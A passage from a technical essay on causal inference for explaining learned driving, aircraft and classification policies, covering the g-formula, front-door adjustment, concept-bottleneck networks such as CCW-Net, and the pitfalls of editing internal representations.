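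Developers have an advantage over epidemiologists because they know every input to their policy, whereas nobody can list everything a doctor noticed about a patient. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the condition of no unmeasured confounding holds automatically when the analyst deploys the policy herself, because she has measured everything its actions depend on. In practice, this means logging the memory state, all sensor inputs and every takeover.

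But a complete record can violate positivity, just as recording the whole camera image does, because a policy without randomness always acts the same way on the same inputs and memory.

### The g-formula for two steps

If both conditions hold, the investigator can compute the braking under any imposed sequence of concept values. She uses the first condition in the first line, averages over the situations that follow c₁ in the second, and uses the second condition in the third. The last line uses consistency:

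$$
\begin{aligned}
E[Y(c_1,c_2)] &= E[Y(c_1,c_2)\mid c_1] \\
&= \sum_l E[Y(c_1,c_2)\mid c_1,l]\,P(l\mid c_1) \\
&= \sum_l E[Y(c_1,c_2)\mid c_1,l,c_2]\,P(l\mid c_1) \\
&= \sum_l E[Y\mid c_1,l,c_2]\,P(l\mid c_1)
\end{aligned}
$$

The result is Robins's g-formula, which weights each situation by P(l | c₁), how often it follows the first concept value. This keeps the part of the effect that C₁ has by changing the situation. Ordinary adjustment would omit that part because it weights each situation by P(l), how common it is overall.

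In an invented example, the concept is on at the first moment in half of all approaches, at random. The policy pulls out into the next lane (L = 1) with probability 0.8 if the concept is on and 0.2 if it is off. In the next lane the camera usually picks up a queue further on, so the concept is on at the second moment with probability 0.9, compared with 0.1 if the car stayed in its lane (L = 0). The policy then brakes with probability 0.1 + 0.6L, because it reacts to the lane directly rather than through the concept.

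So C₂ has no effect on the braking. C₁ raises the probability of braking by 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.36, entirely through the lane change.

An analyst who ignores L finds braking in 64% of approaches with C₂ on and 16% of those with C₂ off, and reports an effect of 0.48. Comparing only approaches with the same C₁ reduces this false effect only to 0.40. If she puts L into a regression along with both concepts, the false effect of C₂ disappears, but so does the true effect of C₁, because C₁ makes no difference among cars in the same lane.

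The g-formula gives 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 with C₁ on and 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.22 with C₁ off, whatever the value of C₂.

| Method | Effect of C₁ | Effect of C₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.36 | 0 |
| Simple comparison, ignoring L | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Regression that includes L | 0 | 0 |
| g-formula | 0.36 | 0 |

The regression's estimate of zero for C₁ is correct only for the effect that bypasses the lane. A developer who read it as the whole effect might conclude that a false alarm at the first moment was harmless.

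*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives a second reason not to hold such a variable fixed, which is that doing so can create a relation where none existed, as Robins and Greenland warned. Suppose the car pulls out whenever the concept C₁ comes on or there are roadworks in its lane. Roadworks affect half of all approaches, independently of C₁, and the policy brakes with probability 0.7 in roadworks and 0.1 elsewhere, whatever the car's lane. The concept then has no effect on braking. Cars that pulled out with the concept off must have met roadworks, so they brake 70% of the time. Only half of the cars that pulled out with the concept on met roadworks, so they brake 40% of the time. Among cars that pulled out, the concept therefore seems to reduce braking by 30 percentage points.

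The g-formula gives 40% for either value of C₁, even if nobody recorded the roadworks. In this example, a hidden cause of the situation and the braking does not bias the estimate, provided it influences the later concept only through the recorded lane.

Weighting is another way to get the same answer. Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, weight each case by the inverse of the probability of its treatment. In the first example, to estimate braking with the concept on at both moments, the analyst weights each such approach by 1/(0.5 × 0.9), or about 2.2, if the car pulled out, and by 1/(0.5 × 0.1), or 20, if it stayed in its lane. The weighted average is again 0.58. But the approaches in which the car stayed in its lane make up only 1% of the log and get a fifth of the total weight, so in a small log a few unusual drives could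 change the result a lot. With more time steps, more probabilities are multiplied together and the weights can become very large.

Neither calculation detects when ignorability fails. In a one-step example from Bareinboim and colleagues, both give an expected reward of 0 for an action when the true value is 0.4, because a hidden factor affects the choice of action and the reward.

### Memory and the corridor wall

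Memory can confound a log, as the corridor maze of Déletang and colleagues shows. One agent remembered the floor cue, while the other stored it by following a wall. In at least 98% of runs, each agent walked along the wall on the side where it would later turn, so the wall an agent follows predicts its turn almost perfectly in either agent's log.

The relation between the wall and the turn is due to confounding in the agent with memory, because the remembered cue determines both, but in the other agent the wall causes the turn. Adding the cue to the log would hardly help, because with a given cue, an agent was at the "wrong" wall in fewer than 2% of runs, and whatever put it there might also have affected its turn.

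The researchers drew the question as a causal diagram with three variables: the cue, the agent's position partway along the corridor, and the final turn. If an agent relies on the wall, the diagram has no arrow directly from the cue to the turn. The researchers tested for that arrow by pushing the agent to the opposite wall. They let each run begin normally, decided at random after three steps whether to push, and collected 1,000 runs for each case.

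Only an intervention in the middle of the run can distinguish the two agents. Changing the cue at the start would have changed both the wall and the memory, so both agents would have turned to match the new cue.

Even this push may have had side effects. The agent without memory went left in 10.7% of runs after a grass cue and a push to the right-hand wall, but in only about 2% after a sand cue, when it normally walked along that wall by itself. It could not have remembered the grass, so perhaps the push left it in places it rarely reached on its own.

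### Random changes to the actions

Pushing an agent to the other wall tests one hypothesis at a time. Another approach is to randomise the actions and look for whatever affects the reward. *Causal policy ranking* (2021) replaces a policy's chosen actions with random ones and ranks the decisions by how much the replacement affects the reward. Kekić and colleagues make smaller changes, adding a random shift from a normal distribution to every action.

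The policy's memory and surroundings cannot influence the random shifts added to its braking. Suppose each unit of braking adds 1 to the reward, and each unit of an unlogged hazard U makes the policy brake one unit harder and lowers the reward by 3. If the policy's chosen braking is U plus independent noise, both with variance 1, each extra unit of chosen braking predicts an extra half unit of U. Regressing reward on chosen braking then gives 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, so braking looks harmful. Regressing reward on the random shifts gives the correct effect, 1.

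An episode can have many time steps, and a separate effect for each would explain little. Kekić and colleagues therefore learn a simplified causal model with two variables, the total reward Y and a single cause Z, which summarizes the episode's states and actions. One learned function computes Z from the episode, and another converts the random changes to the actions into a change in Z. Training adjusts both functions until the simplified model responds to interventions roughly as the full system does.

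The method builds Z as a sum with a separate term for each feature at each time step, so a heatmap can show, for instance, which joint angles at which moments go with high reward. For a class of models with additive noise, an exact summary is provably unique up to scale and offset, if one exists. On ten synthetic models with a known answer, the method found it.

In the first of two test tasks, the policy has to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. One trained policy received more reward when it swung clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical and the starting positions were uniformly random. Another often failed to keep the pendulum upright, letting it tip over one way and then driving it through a full turn. According to the learned model, more torque in the opposite direction, particularly late in the episode, would raise the reward.

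The second task was simulated table tennis, with a robot arm driven by eight artificial muscles. Reward was high when the arm swung back before the ball arrived and low when it swung forward too early. Balls near the outside edge of the table or bouncing close to the net were harder to return. The positions of 400 missed balls fitted this pattern.

The evidence is stronger for the advice about torque, because the researchers randomised torque but not the arm's position. An awkward ball might cause both an early swing and a poor return. The simplified model rules this out by assuming that Z is independent of all other influences on the reward. This is again a no-confounding condition, applied to the summary instead of the individual actions.

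Kekić and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees cover only certain kinds of model, and that policies with image inputs may need extra processing. Adding small random changes also suits continuous actions such as torque better than a choice between two lanes. On a real road, random changes to the steering would have to be very small to be safe, and small changes reveal little about what would happen if the policy acted very differently.

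### Explaining decisions from records alone

Doctors can't add random amounts to their prescriptions to help an analyst. Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, explain medical decisions from patient records alone. They treat each decision as an attempt to earn a reward, and define this reward as a weighted sum of what would happen next. With tumour volume V and side effects S, the reward for treatment a after history h is

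$$R(h,a) = w_V\,E[V_{\text{next}}(a) \mid h] + w_S\,E[S_{\text{next}}(a) \mid h]$$

The weights explain the policy. For example, a doctor whose choices fit a large negative weight on tumour volume and a small negative weight on side effects is treating aggressively.

To estimate the outcome of a treatment that the patient didn't receive, Bica and colleagues assume consistency, overlap (their term for positivity) and ignorability at every step (which they also call "no hidden confounders"). Their method adjusts for recorded confounders that change over time. Without this adjustment, a helpful treatment could look harmful if doctors give it to patients whose tumours have been growing for weeks and who are also more prone to severe side effects.

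In a test on 10,000 simulated patient histories, where the doctor's true weights were known, the method recovered those weights better than the alternatives did. A version that used only the current observation failed. But the simulated doctor saw nothing that the records lacked, so the ignorability assumption was true by construction.

They then analysed records of 6,631 intensive-care patients who had received antibiotics. The largest weight was on temperature, followed by white blood cell count, which agrees with clinical practice, and the learned policy matched 83.4% of the doctors' actions. Neither result tests the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. A doctor may give antibiotics because a patient looks gravely ill in a way the record doesn't capture, and the patient's fever may then persist because the illness was severe. Antibiotics would then look less effective in the data than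 they are, yet a model could still predict most prescriptions.

Bica and colleagues say they only want to describe how doctors effectively behave, and don't claim that doctors calculate these outcomes. But the weights depend on the estimated effects of treatment, so errors in those estimates can make the description wrong too.

### A measured mediator in place of the assumption

Shi and colleagues allow a hidden factor to influence both the action and its results. (Other methods use proxies for the hidden factor.) Their approach requires a recorded mediator between the action and the results. In the ride-hailing example, the action is whether to recommend a discount programme to a customer, and the mediator is the final discount on the ride. They assume that, given the recorded state:

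- The action affects the reward and the next state only through the mediator.
- No hidden factor affects both the action and the mediator.
- Once the action is also known, no hidden factor affects both the mediator and the reward or next state.
- The hidden factor has no memory, meaning that its past values and earlier events carry no further information about it.

For one step and a fixed state, the effect of an action then follows from Pearl's front-door formula:

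$$E[Y \mid do(a)] = \sum_m P(m \mid a)\sum_{a'} E[Y \mid m,a']\,P(a')$$

The inner sum estimates the mediator's effect while adjusting for the action, and the outer sum combines this with the action's effect on the mediator. Shi and colleagues prove a version for long sequences that applies the same idea at every step.

In a driving version, the action is a brake command from the policy or a human driver, and the mediator is the measured brake pressure. Half the approaches contain a hazard that nobody logged. The command comes in 90% of approaches with a hazard and 10% of those without. Pressure is high 80% of the time after a command and 20% of the time otherwise. The chance of a near miss starts at 30%, rises by 60 percentage points if there is a hazard, and falls by 20 points if the pressure is high.

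A command therefore reduces near misses by 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. In the log, however, near misses occur in 68% of approaches with a command and 32% of those without, so braking appears to cause them. The front-door formula can be computed without a record of the hazards, and it gives 44% with a command and 56% without, which is the correct 12-point reduction.

A backup controller could invalidate this analysis. If it applies full pressure in every hazard, whatever the command, the hidden hazard affects the mediator directly. Commands then reduce near misses by only 6 points, because they matter only when there is no hazard. The formula instead gives an increase of about 13 points. The ride-hailing example would have the same problem if staff adjusted the final discount because of a storm.

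In a simulation with hidden confounding, Shi and colleagues found that a standard method stayed biased as they added trajectories, while their own method's error shrank towards zero. The simulation satisfied the assumptions about the mediator. The requirement that the hidden factor have no memory is hard to meet on a road, where roadworks can continue for many time steps. This requirement also excludes the agent's own memory as the hidden factor, unless the recorded state already contains that memory.

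For a concept-based explanation, the action would be the vehicle's nearness, the mediator would be the concept representations, and the result would be the braking. A concept bottleneck would meet the first requirement for the network's own output. But the method would then add nothing, because a hidden factor could affect that output only through the representations, and the second requirement already rules out hidden factors that affect both the representations and nearness.

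The formula might help with the car's actual braking, which a human can also cause. Suppose there is a queue round the bend that the camera can't see. The queue makes a nearby stopped vehicle more likely, and a driver who has heard about it on the radio may brake early. The formula could remove this confounding, but only if the driver never brakes for the stopped vehicle itself.

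## Setting the concept's representation inside the network

The front-door formula, like the other methods for analyzing logs, relies on assumptions about unrecorded factors. An engineer with access to the network can drop many of these assumptions by overwriting the concept's representation while the network runs. This tests the model-level claim that the representation drives the output.

### Reading and overwriting

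Reading a representation means recording its value and the network's output for many inputs, then looking for a relation between them. In the earlier linear model, where cones affected both the representation M and the braking, this gave M a coefficient of 0.9 instead of 0.4, because a high M partly indicated that cones were present.

To overwrite M, the engineer replaces its value partway through a run, as in the earlier splice of near and far scenes, but this time with a number m of her choice. The braking still follows its original equation, in which U is the number of cones:

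$$Y(m) = 0.3A + 0.4m + U + \text{noise}$$

She does this twice, once with m and once with m + 1, keeping the scene and random numbers the same. A, U and the noise are identical in both runs, so the braking differs by exactly 0.4. She doesn't need to know that cones exist. If M had no effect on the braking, the difference would be zero.

She has to compare two runs of the same scene, or scenes to which she assigned the values at random. If she raised M in scenes with cones and compared them with unedited scenes without cones, the confounding would return.

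An analyst who can't overwrite the concept's representation has to correct for confounding statistically. In *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, Bahadori and Heckerman (2021) do this for concepts correlated with confounding information in the network's features. They use a two-stage regression borrowed from work on instrumental variables, which affect the outcome only through the supposed cause. Their correction improved the ranking of concepts by contribution, but it depends on an assumed causal diagram.

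### Early uses

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* explains that researchers began to edit concept-like representations to test whether they affect a network's behaviour. Without evidence that they do, a sceptic can dismiss them as by-products. Some early studies altered a language model's hidden state, the numbers it passes from layer to layer, so that it treated a noun as a verb. Another study edited a model's stored facts so that Pierre Curie's field was medicine, and the model's predictions about his accomplishments changed accordingly.

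Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) introduced the vocabulary of mediation in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They treated individual neurons as mediators between a prompt, such as "The nurse said that", and the relative probabilities of two continuations, such as "he" and "she". They could then test which neurons carried the effect of a change in the prompt on the model's gender bias.

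*Using Causal Analysis for Conceptual Deep Learning Explanation* applied the idea to a classifier of chest X-rays. A rule-based program extracted concept labels from radiologists' reports, and a regression found a small set of hidden units associated with each concept. The researchers then used mediation analysis to check that these units influenced the classifier's output. Selecting units by regression before intervening on them is sensible because there are far too many units to test every combination.

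### A network built for the test

These studies examined networks that had already been trained. Rountree and colleagues instead designed a network around the intervention, called CCW-Net (Causal Concept Wrapper Network). It extends the CW-Net of the self-driving car and has three parts:

1. A frozen backbone, which is a trained network whose weights no longer change, turns the input X into an internal summary Z.
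2. A concept encoder turns Z into one vector per concept, which Rountree and colleagues call a slot. Training on concept labels pushes a slot's length towards 1 when the concept is present and towards 0 when it is absent.
3. An output head computes the output from the slots alone, using a weighted sum of them.

CCW-Net trains a new encoder and head to imitate expert behaviour, so its explanations describe the new head's output, not the original policy's behaviour.

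Setting a slot to zero removes its contribution to the weighted sum, but the slot still receives a weight. The weights are proportional to e^s, where s is a score computed from each slot. Suppose e^s is 3 for "stopped vehicle" and 1 for "wet road", so their weights are 75% and 25%. A zeroed slot has a score of 0, and e^0 = 1, so zeroing "stopped vehicle" makes both weights 50%. This doubles the contribution of "wet road". The change in the output is therefore an effect of overwriting the "stopped vehicle" slot, but part of it comes through "wet road".

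### The causal losses

A loss is a penalty that training tries to reduce. CCW-Net has three main causal losses, in addition to the usual losses for imitation and concept accuracy. Let h(0) be the output when every slot is zero, and let Δⱼ be the change in output when slot j alone goes from zero to its actual value. Let Δ̃ⱼ be the change in output when slot j takes a value typical of the opposite label and the other slots keep their actual values. Y is the expert's output, and Ŷ is the network's.

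$$L_{\text{necessity}} = E\Big[\sum_{j\ \text{absent}} \|\tilde\Delta_j\|^2\Big]$$

$$L_{\text{sufficiency}} = E\Big[\big\|h(0) + \sum_{j\ \text{present}} \Delta_j - Y\big\|^2\Big]$$

$$L_{\text{independence}} = E\Big[\big\|\hat Y - h(0) - \sum_{j} \Delta_j\big\|^2\Big]$$

The sufficiency loss is low when the separate contributions of the concepts present add up to the expert's output. An optional fourth loss requires each present concept to contribute at least an equal share, so that a few concepts don't account for the whole output.

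The independence loss is low when the contributions of all the slots add up to the network's output. It penalises policies that need a combination of concepts, such as the earlier one that brakes only if a vehicle is both stationary and in the car's lane. Explanations that give each concept a separate share of the output then become more accurate, partly because training has discouraged policies that they would describe badly. This is a drawback if the task requires combinations.

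On an empty road, the necessity loss sets the "stopped vehicle" slot to a value typical of a road with a stopped vehicle, then penalises the network if its output changes. (Ordinarily, a concept is necessary if the output would change without it.) But the policy should brake when a stopped van produces a similar value. If contributions simply add up, the same value can't cause braking in one scene and have no effect in another.

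The conflict is mild at the weights Rountree and colleagues chose, 1 for imitation and 0.1 for each causal loss. Suppose half of all scenes contain a van, the expert brakes by 1 for it, and a slot that is on always adds b. In the van scenes, the imitation and sufficiency losses penalise (b − 1)² with a total weight of 1.1. In the empty scenes, the necessity loss penalises b² with weight 0.1. The total loss is lowest at b = 1.1/1.2, or about 0.92, which is close to the expert's 1. A slot made of several numbers could avoid the conflict, because the substituted vector can point in a direction that doesn't affect the head's output.

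### The proof that ignorability holds

CCW-Net satisfies the mediator–outcome condition because of how its parts connect. Rountree and colleagues prove this for a version in which every part may use random numbers:

$$Z = f(X, U_f), \qquad M = g(Z, U_g), \qquad \hat Y = h(M, U_h)$$

Here M stands for all the slots together. The randomness could come from dropout, which switches off random units, or from a policy that samples its actions. The main premise is that the head's noise is independent of everything upstream:

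$$U_h \perp\!\!\!\perp (X, U_f, U_g)$$

The proof then takes four steps:

1. Set the slots to a fixed value m. The output becomes Ŷ(m) = h(m, U_h), which depends only on the head's noise.
2. The slots' natural value M depends only on X, U_f and U_g.
3. The head's noise is independent of X, U_f and U_g, so Ŷ(m) is independent of X and M together.
4. Therefore Ŷ(m) is also independent of M among cases with the same input, or Ŷ(m) ⊥ M | X.

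If a second model supplies a slot's value, as in the necessity loss, its random numbers must also be independent of the head's noise.

The third step is the more useful result because it lets an analyst compare slots and outputs across different scenes, rather than only among cases with the same input, which normally all have the same M. She can learn from the log how the head responds to any combination of slots recorded there, and needs to overwrite slots only for combinations that the log lacks.

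The proof starts from the slots, so it supports only claims about the model. Rountree and colleagues therefore describe each effect as the effect of concepts on output within the model, "not a claim about inputs or observations to output effects".

### Networks in which the proof fails

Many networks have connections that bypass the concepts. If the head also receives the summary Z, the output with the slots set to m is

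$$\hat Y(m) = h(m, Z, U_h)$$

It now depends on Z, which also determines M, so the first step of the proof fails. In the linear model, this would be the path from cones to the brakes that bypasses M. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have such paths around every layer. A unit in a transformer might track a concept well even though most of the information about that concept reaches the output by other paths.

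Shared memory has the same effect. Suppose a policy stores a roadworks sign in memory, and this memory raises M by 1 and directly raises braking by 0.6, while each unit of M adds 0.4 to braking. In a log where only the memory varies, braking would rise by 1.0 with each unit of M, although M causes only 0.4 of that rise. A memory inside the head breaks the proof even if it stores only earlier slots, because the output then depends on more than the current slots.

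Shared randomness can cause confounding even with the same input and the same memory. Suppose the encoder and the head both add the same random number e:

$$M = m_0 + e, \qquad \hat Y = 0.4M + e$$

If the engineer runs one image many times and regresses the output on M, she gets a slope of 1.4 instead of 0.4. This could happen if a programmer draws one noise vector per run and passes it to several layers.

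Overwriting still gives 0.4 in the last two examples, provided the engineer restores the same memory and random numbers for both runs. With a bypassing path, it also gives the effect of M while the rest of the network's activity stays as it was. But she can no longer be sure that the slots carry all of the input's influence, or that a log would give the same answer as an intervention. If the policy has memory, she must also decide how long to record its actions, because an overwritten slot can change what the policy stores and so affect its actions several seconds later.

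### What the share of effect measures

Rountree and colleagues report what fraction of the effect on the output passes through active concepts, meaning those labelled present. The calculation is easiest to follow in their aircraft task, where a policy flies behind another aircraft by giving pitch and roll commands. The task has two pairs of concepts, and one concept from each pair is always active. The first pair is "lead pursuit", where the nose points ahead of the other aircraft, and "lag pursuit", where it points behind. The second pair is "climb" and "dive".

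Take moments with lead pursuit and a climb. The first comparison replaces the climb with a dive and keeps lead pursuit. The researchers take the slots from real inputs in similar situations, switch them one group at a time from climb values to dive values, and record how far each switch moves the output, averaged over all orders of switching. The "climb" and "dive" slots switch together as one group. This comparison supplies the effects of the "lead" and "lag" slots, whose labels did not change. A second comparison, which replaces lead pursuit with lag pursuit, supplies the effects of the "climb" and "dive" slots. The share of slot j is then

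$$\rho_j = \frac{\|\mathrm{IE}_j\|}{\sum_k \|\mathrm{IE}_k\|}$$

where IEⱼ is the average change in output through that slot.

Suppose that replacing the climb with a dive changes the pitch command by 1.00 through the "climb" and "dive" slots, 0.06 through "lead" and 0.01 through "lag". Replacing lead pursuit with lag pursuit changes it by 0.03 through "climb" and not at all through "dive". The share of the active concepts, "lead" and "climb", is then (0.06 + 0.03)/(0.06 + 0.01 + 0.03), or 90%. This calculation leaves out the largest change, 1.00.

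The share therefore mostly reflects how far a slot moves the output when another concept's label changes. A low share for the active concepts is a bad sign, because it means slots for absent concepts are influencing the output when they should be idle. A high share is weaker evidence, because if the "lead" slot also carried information about climbing and diving, its effect in the first comparison would grow, and so would the active concepts' share.

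CarRacing, a simple driving game seen from above, needs an exception because exactly one of its three concepts ("straight", "left" and "right") is active at a time. Every comparison replaces the active concept with another, so the active concept's slot is always one of the two that are switched. Rountree and colleagues credit the active concept with the average effect of switching both slots, its own and its replacement's.

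This calculation can credit a slot that does nothing. Suppose the "straight" slot has no effect, the "left" slot steers left by 1, and the "right" slot steers right by 1. Replacing "straight" with "left" changes the steering by 1, entirely through the "left" slot, but the calculation credits "straight". The other two slots have no effect in the comparisons where their own labels stay the same, so "straight" gets 100% of the credit.

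The third task is to recognise 200 species of bird from 112 visual attributes. Each species has a fixed list of attributes, so the researchers couldn't find enough images that differed in the required way. Instead, they set each concept in turn to absent and recorded how much the output changed. This tests the effect of changing a single concept, but mainly for concepts that are present, because setting a concept to absent hardly changes anything if the network has already correctly recognised that it is absent.

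### Results

| Task | CCW-Net | Same network without causal losses | Earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% (CW-Net) |
| CarRacing | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% (CW-Net) |
| Birds | Not trained | 91.3% | 41.6% (concept bottleneck) |

CW-Net identified the aircraft concepts with 91.2% accuracy for the pursuit pair and 98.2% for climb and dive, but absent concepts accounted for as much of the measured effect as active ones. Its result in CarRacing was arguably worse, because a slot whose label stayed the same changed the output about as much, on average, as the two slots whose labels changed did combined.

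A disentanglement test, which scores how well each slot tracks a single concept, would not have revealed this. CW-Net scored 0.998 out of 1 on the aircraft task. Another method, iVAE, scored 1.000, but its active concepts carried only 47.6% of the effect.

Most of the improvement comes from the architecture. The causal losses add 6.4 points on aircraft control and 2.3 on CarRacing, the latter well within the uncertainty. When Rountree and colleagues added the losses to CW-Net, its share rose only to 51.7% on aircraft control and 37.2% on CarRacing, and the imitation error increased in both. In a separate set of runs, the losses raised CCW-Net's share by 8.1 points on aircraft control and 11.8 on CarRacing when each slot had 16 numbers. With one number per slot, the changes were −0.9 and 2.4 points. This may be because the necessity and sufficiency losses unavoidably conflict when a slot has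 only one number, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

The CarRacing figure also came with a higher imitation error. CCW-Net used one number per slot there, and its error was 0.0419, compared with 0.0015 for CW-Net. On visual inspection, both policies completed the task. With 16 numbers per slot, CCW-Net's error fell to 0.0025 and its share to 75.3%, which is still more than twice CW-Net's share. The 16-number setting is probably the fairer comparison.

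An individual concept's share is much less stable than the total. During lead pursuit with a climb, "lead" accounted for 62.8% on average and "climb" for 32.0%, but the confidence interval on each was about 16 points either way. With ten training runs, intervals that wide imply a standard deviation of more than 20 points between runs, so retraining the same network on the same data could change which of the two concepts appears to matter more.

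The bird result compares architectures only, because neither network was trained with the causal losses. Part of the gap might come from ordinary recognition errors. At 97.7% accuracy over 112 attributes, the concept bottleneck gets two to three attributes wrong per image on average, while CCW-Net, at 99.6%, gets fewer than one wrong. If a network wrongly detects an absent attribute, switching that attribute off will affect the output, and only about seven attributes per image are present. The backbone had also seen about 80% of the test images during training, which could make both networks look more accurate than they would be on new images.

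### Values the network never produces

Overwriting the concept's representation removes confounding, but it can put the network in a state that no input would cause. The result then correctly describes how the network responds to the edit, but it may be misleading about how the network works on real scenes.

An edit can easily push activations outside their natural range by accident. Suppose the natural values of two activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first activation from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce a point outside the natural range unless that range is a box aligned with the axes. They also found that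 three common editing methods produce such points in real networks.

A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers. It can mislead if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues built a small example with three units whose activities add up to a score. A positive score means class A and zero means class B. Each class has two natural patterns. The edit adds the difference between the average A pattern and the average B pattern, a common way to turn one concept into another.

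| Pattern entering the layer | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edited patterns change to class A, so the edit seems to work perfectly, but the result is misleading for the first pattern only. That pattern changes class through unit 3, which no natural pattern activates. The second does so through unit 1, which one of the natural A patterns also uses.

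Grant and colleagues then moved the edited patterns to the nearest mixture of the two natural A patterns. The class no longer changed, which they took as confirmation that the unnatural activity had caused the effect. However, an average of natural patterns can be unnatural. Both edited patterns end up at the exact average of the two A patterns, which the network gives a score of zero, so the class change would have disappeared whichever unit had responded.

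An edit can also seem harmless in one setting but change behaviour in another. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a context signal that can trigger it. By their equations, the unedited first B pattern changes to class C when the signal exceeds 1.25, but after the edit 0.75 is enough. Likewise, an engineer who tested an edit to a driving policy only on dry roads might miss a change in how the policy responds to rain.

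### Right answers through the wrong pathway

In a real network, nobody knows which successful edits used a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted such pathways in four language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit responds only when a certain pattern of activity is stronger than it is on any of the test prompts, so the models behave normally until somebody edits them. The edits were meant to change the grammatical number of a verb's subject, or the gender behind the next pronoun after a phrase like "The king from Paris said that". An edit had succeeded through the wrong mechanism if it produced the intended answer but failed with the planted pathways switched off.

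In the gender task, distrusting edits that move a representation far from its usual values worked worse than guessing. Liu and Chen scored each test by the probability that it ranks a wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. Two common measures of distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46. Wrong-mechanism successes tended to stay closer to the usual values than genuine ones, perhaps because a small push was enough to activate a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism needed a larger push.

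Their alternative forces each later neuron, after the edit, back into the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. It scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that compares combinations did better in several cases, but not reliably. Forcing neurons into range can also make later layers compensate, which distorts the measurement.

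Searching for an edit makes the problem worse. In distributed alignment search, an algorithm looks for a direction in the activations along which swapping values between two inputs also swaps the answers. When Liu and Chen ran it on the gender task in models with planted pathways of the more visible kinds, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways, so a high success rate was no evidence about the model's own mechanism. In GPT-2, the smallest model, a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers reduced that share from nearly all to under 5%. But when they also barred the search from the directions that carried the genuine signal, 92–100% of the remaining gender successes were still false.

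These pathways were planted, so the figures don't show how common the problem is in ordinary networks. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits relied on neurons outside their usual range. The main exception was a restricted search in Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of 154 successes on the verb task did. Without a planted pathway to switch off, Liu and Chen can't confirm that these 49 used the wrong mechanism. The low rates elsewhere are only partly reassuring, because the same check caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes that used the visible planted pathways but at most 2.6% of those that relied on unusual combinations.

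Unusual combinations are the more likely problem for concept slots. CCW-Net's evaluation on aircraft control and CarRacing fills every slot with a value from a real input and uses only combinations of labels that occur in the data, but the values in one set may come from different moments. Its training departs further from the data, because the sufficiency and independence losses switch on one slot with all the others at zero, while an aircraft in the aircraft task always has two active concepts. In the bird test, removing one attribute from a species usually leaves a list of attributes that no bird in the data has.

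The head of a concept bottleneck receives only the slots, so the engineer can check an edit in a way most networks don't allow, by searching the log for a real scene whose slots nearly match the edited ones. If the head's output varies smoothly with the slots, the output recorded for that scene should be close to the output after the edit. If the log has no such scene, the measured effect depends on how the head extrapolates.

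## Checking that the representation stands for the concept

Swapping the names of the "stopped vehicle" and "wet road" slots in CCW-Net would not change how overwriting either slot affects the brakes. The proof of ignorability would still hold, because it doesn't depend on what the slots mean. But the explanations would be wrong. An explanation names a concept, so its correctness also depends on whether the representation stands for that concept.

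The link between the concept and its representation must meet the treatment–mediator condition, with the concept as the treatment and the representation as the mediator. This means that no unmeasured variable may confound the two. For example, traffic cones confound the link between stopped vehicles and their representation if they appear alongside stopped vehicles and also increase the representation's value.

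### Features that occur together

An encoder learns to predict concept labels, and it will use any feature that helps. Suppose it has learned from a log in which stopped vehicles and cones mostly occur together:

| Scene | Share of the log | Representation M |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 0.05 |
| Cones only | 5% | 0.60 |
| Vehicle only | 5% | 0.35 |
| Both | 45% | 0.90 |

If a value above 0.5 counts as a detection, concept accuracy is 90%. M is 0.74 higher, on average, in scenes with a vehicle than in scenes without one. But adding a vehicle to a scene raises M by only 0.30, while adding cones raises it by 0.55. Overwriting M would not reveal that cones raise it more than a vehicle does, because overwriting bypasses the encoder.

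An engineer could find the problem with the earlier tests on parked vans or edited frames if she recorded M instead of the braking.

Amazon Science's *Improving explainable AI's explanations* gives the example of a network trained on photographs in which birds with spatulate (spoon-shaped) bills are always on the water. The network may learn to detect such bills by the water, and then wrongly detect one on a starling beside a lake. Bahadori and Heckerman found a possible sign of such confusion in a standard set of bird photographs with 312 annotated concepts. For 112 of these concepts, a model predicted the annotation better from the photograph than from the species. The ten concepts with the largest gaps were all colours of the back or upper tail, which light and background easily distort. Noise in the annotations could also explain part of these gaps.

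### Leakage

Even a representation that detects its concept perfectly can carry other information as well, which is called leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of it with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be a concept's true label, M its representation and Y the correct answer to the task. Then

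$$\text{Inter-concept leakage:}\quad I(M_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$$

$$\text{Task leakage:}\quad I(M_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

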